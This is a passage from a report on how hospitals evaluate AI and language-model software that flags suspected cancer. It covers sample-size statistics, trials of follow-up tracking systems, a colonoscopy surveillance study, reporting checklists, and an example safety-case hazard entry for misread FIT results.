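(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is 31/33, n is 33 and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 80% to 98%. In 100 similar patients, the model might miss 2 of these tumours or 20. For Tev1, which found 16 of the 33, the interval is 32% to 65%. So 33 cases are enough to show that GLM-5.3-flash is better than Tev1 at this task, but far too few to show that it is safe.

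Trials of patient outcomes need to include even more patients with cancer. For example, a trial needs about 385 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share found at an early stage, at the usual level of statistical significance. If 7% of urgent referrals have cancer, that means about 5,500 referrals per group. Randomising whole practices raises the number further, because patients at the same practice tend to receive similar care.

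### What have trials found?

The largest body of evidence concerns nodules found on lung scans. Only 3% to 5% turn out to be cancer, but patients often need repeat scans to see whether a nodule is growing, and many never have them. Aunger, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines for the Management and Follow-Up*, reviewed 31 studies of ways to improve follow-up. Every study reported a benefit, perhaps partly because failed attempts went unpublished. Of the 21 non-randomised studies rated for risk of bias, 12 had a serious risk and 8 had a critical risk.

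The review includes one randomised trial of a tracking system that reads text. Yun and colleagues used an algorithm to find outpatients whose radiology reports called for another scan. The system tracked their appointments and sent reminders when appointments were overdue, while the comparison group got a single text message. With the system, 111 of 159 patients (70%) completed follow-up, compared with 63 of 116 (54%) without it. That is about one more patient completing follow-up for every six or seven tracked.

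That is a useful result, but the trial can't separate the benefit of reading the reports from that of sending more reminders. The follow-up rates also don't show how many recommendations the algorithm missed. And the reports covered many kinds of outpatient scan, so the result doesn't show an effect on cancer.

Lim and colleagues used software to search CT reports for patients whose lung scans were overdue. Follow-up rose from 21% to 37%, but this was a before-and-after comparison without a significance test. Urbania and colleagues measured an outcome closer to what matters for patients, whether lung cancer was found at an early stage. Their system forwarded suspicious scans to a specialist team and was introduced at different sites in turn. The odds of finding lung cancer early were 24% higher with it (95% interval 9% to 41%). However, the system relied on radiologists to tag the reports,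 so the study supports organised follow-up rather than a text classifier.

A hospital could lose the benefit of an accurate classifier by sending its findings to patients through the wrong channel. In another randomised trial in the review, Loftus and colleagues compared ways of telling patients that a scan had shown something that needed checking. Follow-up was complete for 60% of patients notified by phone call, 59% by letter and 36% through an online portal, compared with 53% under usual care.

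Clinicians also have to respond when a classifier flags a patient. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a 2019 review, describes two randomised trials of software that searched records for patients whose possible cancers needed follow-up. Both led to quicker evaluation. In one, the researchers emailed clinicians, then phoned them, then told their clinical directors, but some clinicians still didn't respond, which reduced the effect.

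*A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results* reports a larger, stepped-wedge trial in which 11 hospital teams tried to improve follow-up of abnormal tests for bowel and lung cancer. Software measured how many results went without follow-up. The follow-up rate changed by −0.8 percentage points for bowel cancer tests (interval −6.9 to +5.3) and by +0.4 points for lung cancer tests (interval −5.2 to +5.9). Measuring the problem and asking teams to work on it did not clearly improve follow-up, though an improvement of five points is still possible.

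### Colonoscopy follow-up in two NHS trusts

In the most relevant recent NHS study, *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis of Colonoscopy and Histopathology*, Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues (2026) retrospectively tested software that recommends when patients should return after having bowel polyps removed. The timing depends on the number, size and type of polyps, which are recorded partly in the colonoscopy report and partly in the pathology report. A language model running on the hospital's own computers extracts these details, and fixed rules based on British guidelines then set the recommended date. Clinicians can check both stages.

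The software's recommendation was right for 96 of 100 procedures at Guy's and St Thomas' in London and 93 of 100 at Sandwell and West Birmingham. It also raised every alert it should have for cancer or more than ten polyps, but there were only five such cases at the first trust and three at the second, so the confidence intervals for sensitivity extend down to 57% and 44%.

Its mistakes on "site checks" are more informative. These are repeat examinations, due within two to six months in this study, for patients who may still have part of a large polyp. The published rates imply that the software missed 6 of the 58 patients who needed a site check.

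Zecevic and colleagues also compared the software's recommendations with what the London trust had booked for 127 patients. A gastroenterologist read each patient's full record, without seeing the software's output, and decided what the guidelines required.

| | Software's recommendation | Actual booking |
|---|---:|---:|
| In line with the guidelines | 88 | 75 |
| Too early or unnecessary | 4 | 7 |
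| Too late or missing | 3 | 13 |
| Patient needed a different pathway | 32 | 32 |

The drop from 13 to 3 is promising because those patients could have had a growing polyp that nobody was watching. But it is easier to recommend the right appointment than to book it. Some appointments may have been late because the clinic was full or the patient put them off, and software would not have prevented those delays.

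The 32 patients in the last row needed something other than standard polyp follow-up, often because of a condition that the two reports did not fully describe. The software had only those reports and, where available, the patient's age, so it gave these patients a standard recommendation. If those recommendations count as wrong, the software was right for 69% of all 127 patients, compared with 59% for the actual bookings. Before using the software, a trust would need a reliable way to identify such patients, and a silent trial would show whether that method worked on new cases.

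### What the checklists and professional bodies ask for

Four guidelines can help a hospital read a study like this one. One of them, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025), lists 19 main items that researchers should report, divided into 50 smaller ones. A hospital should look first for the exact model version, the prompt and settings, how the researchers chose any threshold, and how often the people labelling the documents agreed. Under the guideline, researchers should also report the dates of the oldest and newest text used in development and testing, which help readers judge whether the test documents could have been in the model's training data.

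*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) supplements an older checklist with 18 new or modified items. Several can reveal verification bias. Researchers should report what happened to every participant, whether the people who made the final diagnosis knew the software's result, and how much time passed between that result and the diagnosis. They should also explain how they chose the sample size.

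A checklist can't make researchers do these things, but a hospital can learn a lot from the entries they leave blank. In one copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, filled in for a study that analysed sound recordings, the entries for sample size, fairness and adverse events are blank.

The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline covers early, small-scale use with real clinicians, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. At this stage, researchers should record how often staff overrule the software, whether they follow it when it is wrong, and how it changes their work.

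Unlike TRIPOD-LLM, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps readers judge a study's quality. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, which help readers judge the risk of bias and whether the results apply to their own patients. A study can report every item in TRIPOD-LLM and still do badly on PROBAST+AI. For example, a test on invented referral forms would raise an obvious concern about applicability, even if the researchers described the forms openly.

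Professional bodies give broader advice. In its 2025 guidance on language models, the European Society for Medical Oncology asks hospitals to test background systems before deployment, monitor them for bias and changes in performance, and validate them again when data sources change. An NHS team testing chest X-ray software first ran it silently, in line with the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance on deploying AI, and then used the results in its safety case.

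### A safety case, with one hazard written out

NHS standards require a hospital to produce a safety case. In it, the hospital describes the software and its users, explains how the team looked for hazards, and presents the evidence that the controls work. The hospital also names the people who accepted the remaining risks and states when it would stop using the software. The hazard log lists each way a patient could come to harm. For RAPTOR, the developers and NHS England specialists identified 29 risks.

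One of the most serious hazards for such a system is reading a positive FIT result as negative. The developers propose sending uncertain answers to a person, which would help with some mistakes. But in Abioye and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1's confidence on the FIT field averaged 97% and its accuracy was 92%, so some of its wrong answers may have had high confidence. The invented entry below relies on the laboratory's record instead.

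| Part of the entry | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software reads a positive FIT result as negative |
| Causes | The form contains two results and the software takes the older one; the scan loses a digit; the software treats a blank field as negative |
| Effect | The patient joins the routine queue or goes back to the GP, and a bowel cancer grows for months before anyone finds it |
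| Controls | The system compares each result with the laboratory's record and sends any mismatch to a nurse the same day; it treats a blank field as "unknown" |
| Remaining risk | About 5% of patients have no laboratory record to compare, so up to 0.3 patients a year could have a positive result that the software misreads and nobody checks |
| Evidence | No misreadings in a test on 300 forms with positive results; a silent trial in which the comparison caught every mismatch that staff had planted |
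| Owner and review | The lead bowel cancer nurse reviews the entry every six months and after any change to the form, the scanner or the model |

If the software misreads none of 300 positive forms in a test, its true misreading rate could still be 1%, under the rule for tests with no misses. At that rate, it could misread 6 of the 600 positive results the hospital receives in a year. The laboratory comparison covers 95% of patients, so it would miss 5% of those 6, which is 0.3 patients a year, or about one every three years.

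This estimate assumes that misreadings are equally common on forms with and without a laboratory record, which may not be true. A patient tested elsewhere might have a result that the GP wrote in by hand, and handwriting is among the things these systems read worst. If the software misread 5% of those 30 positive forms, the hazard would affect one or two patients a year, about five times the figure in the log.

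The hospital could remove most of that risk by having a nurse read every referral that has no laboratory record. If it receives 2,000 referrals a year, about 100 will lack one, which is about two a week.
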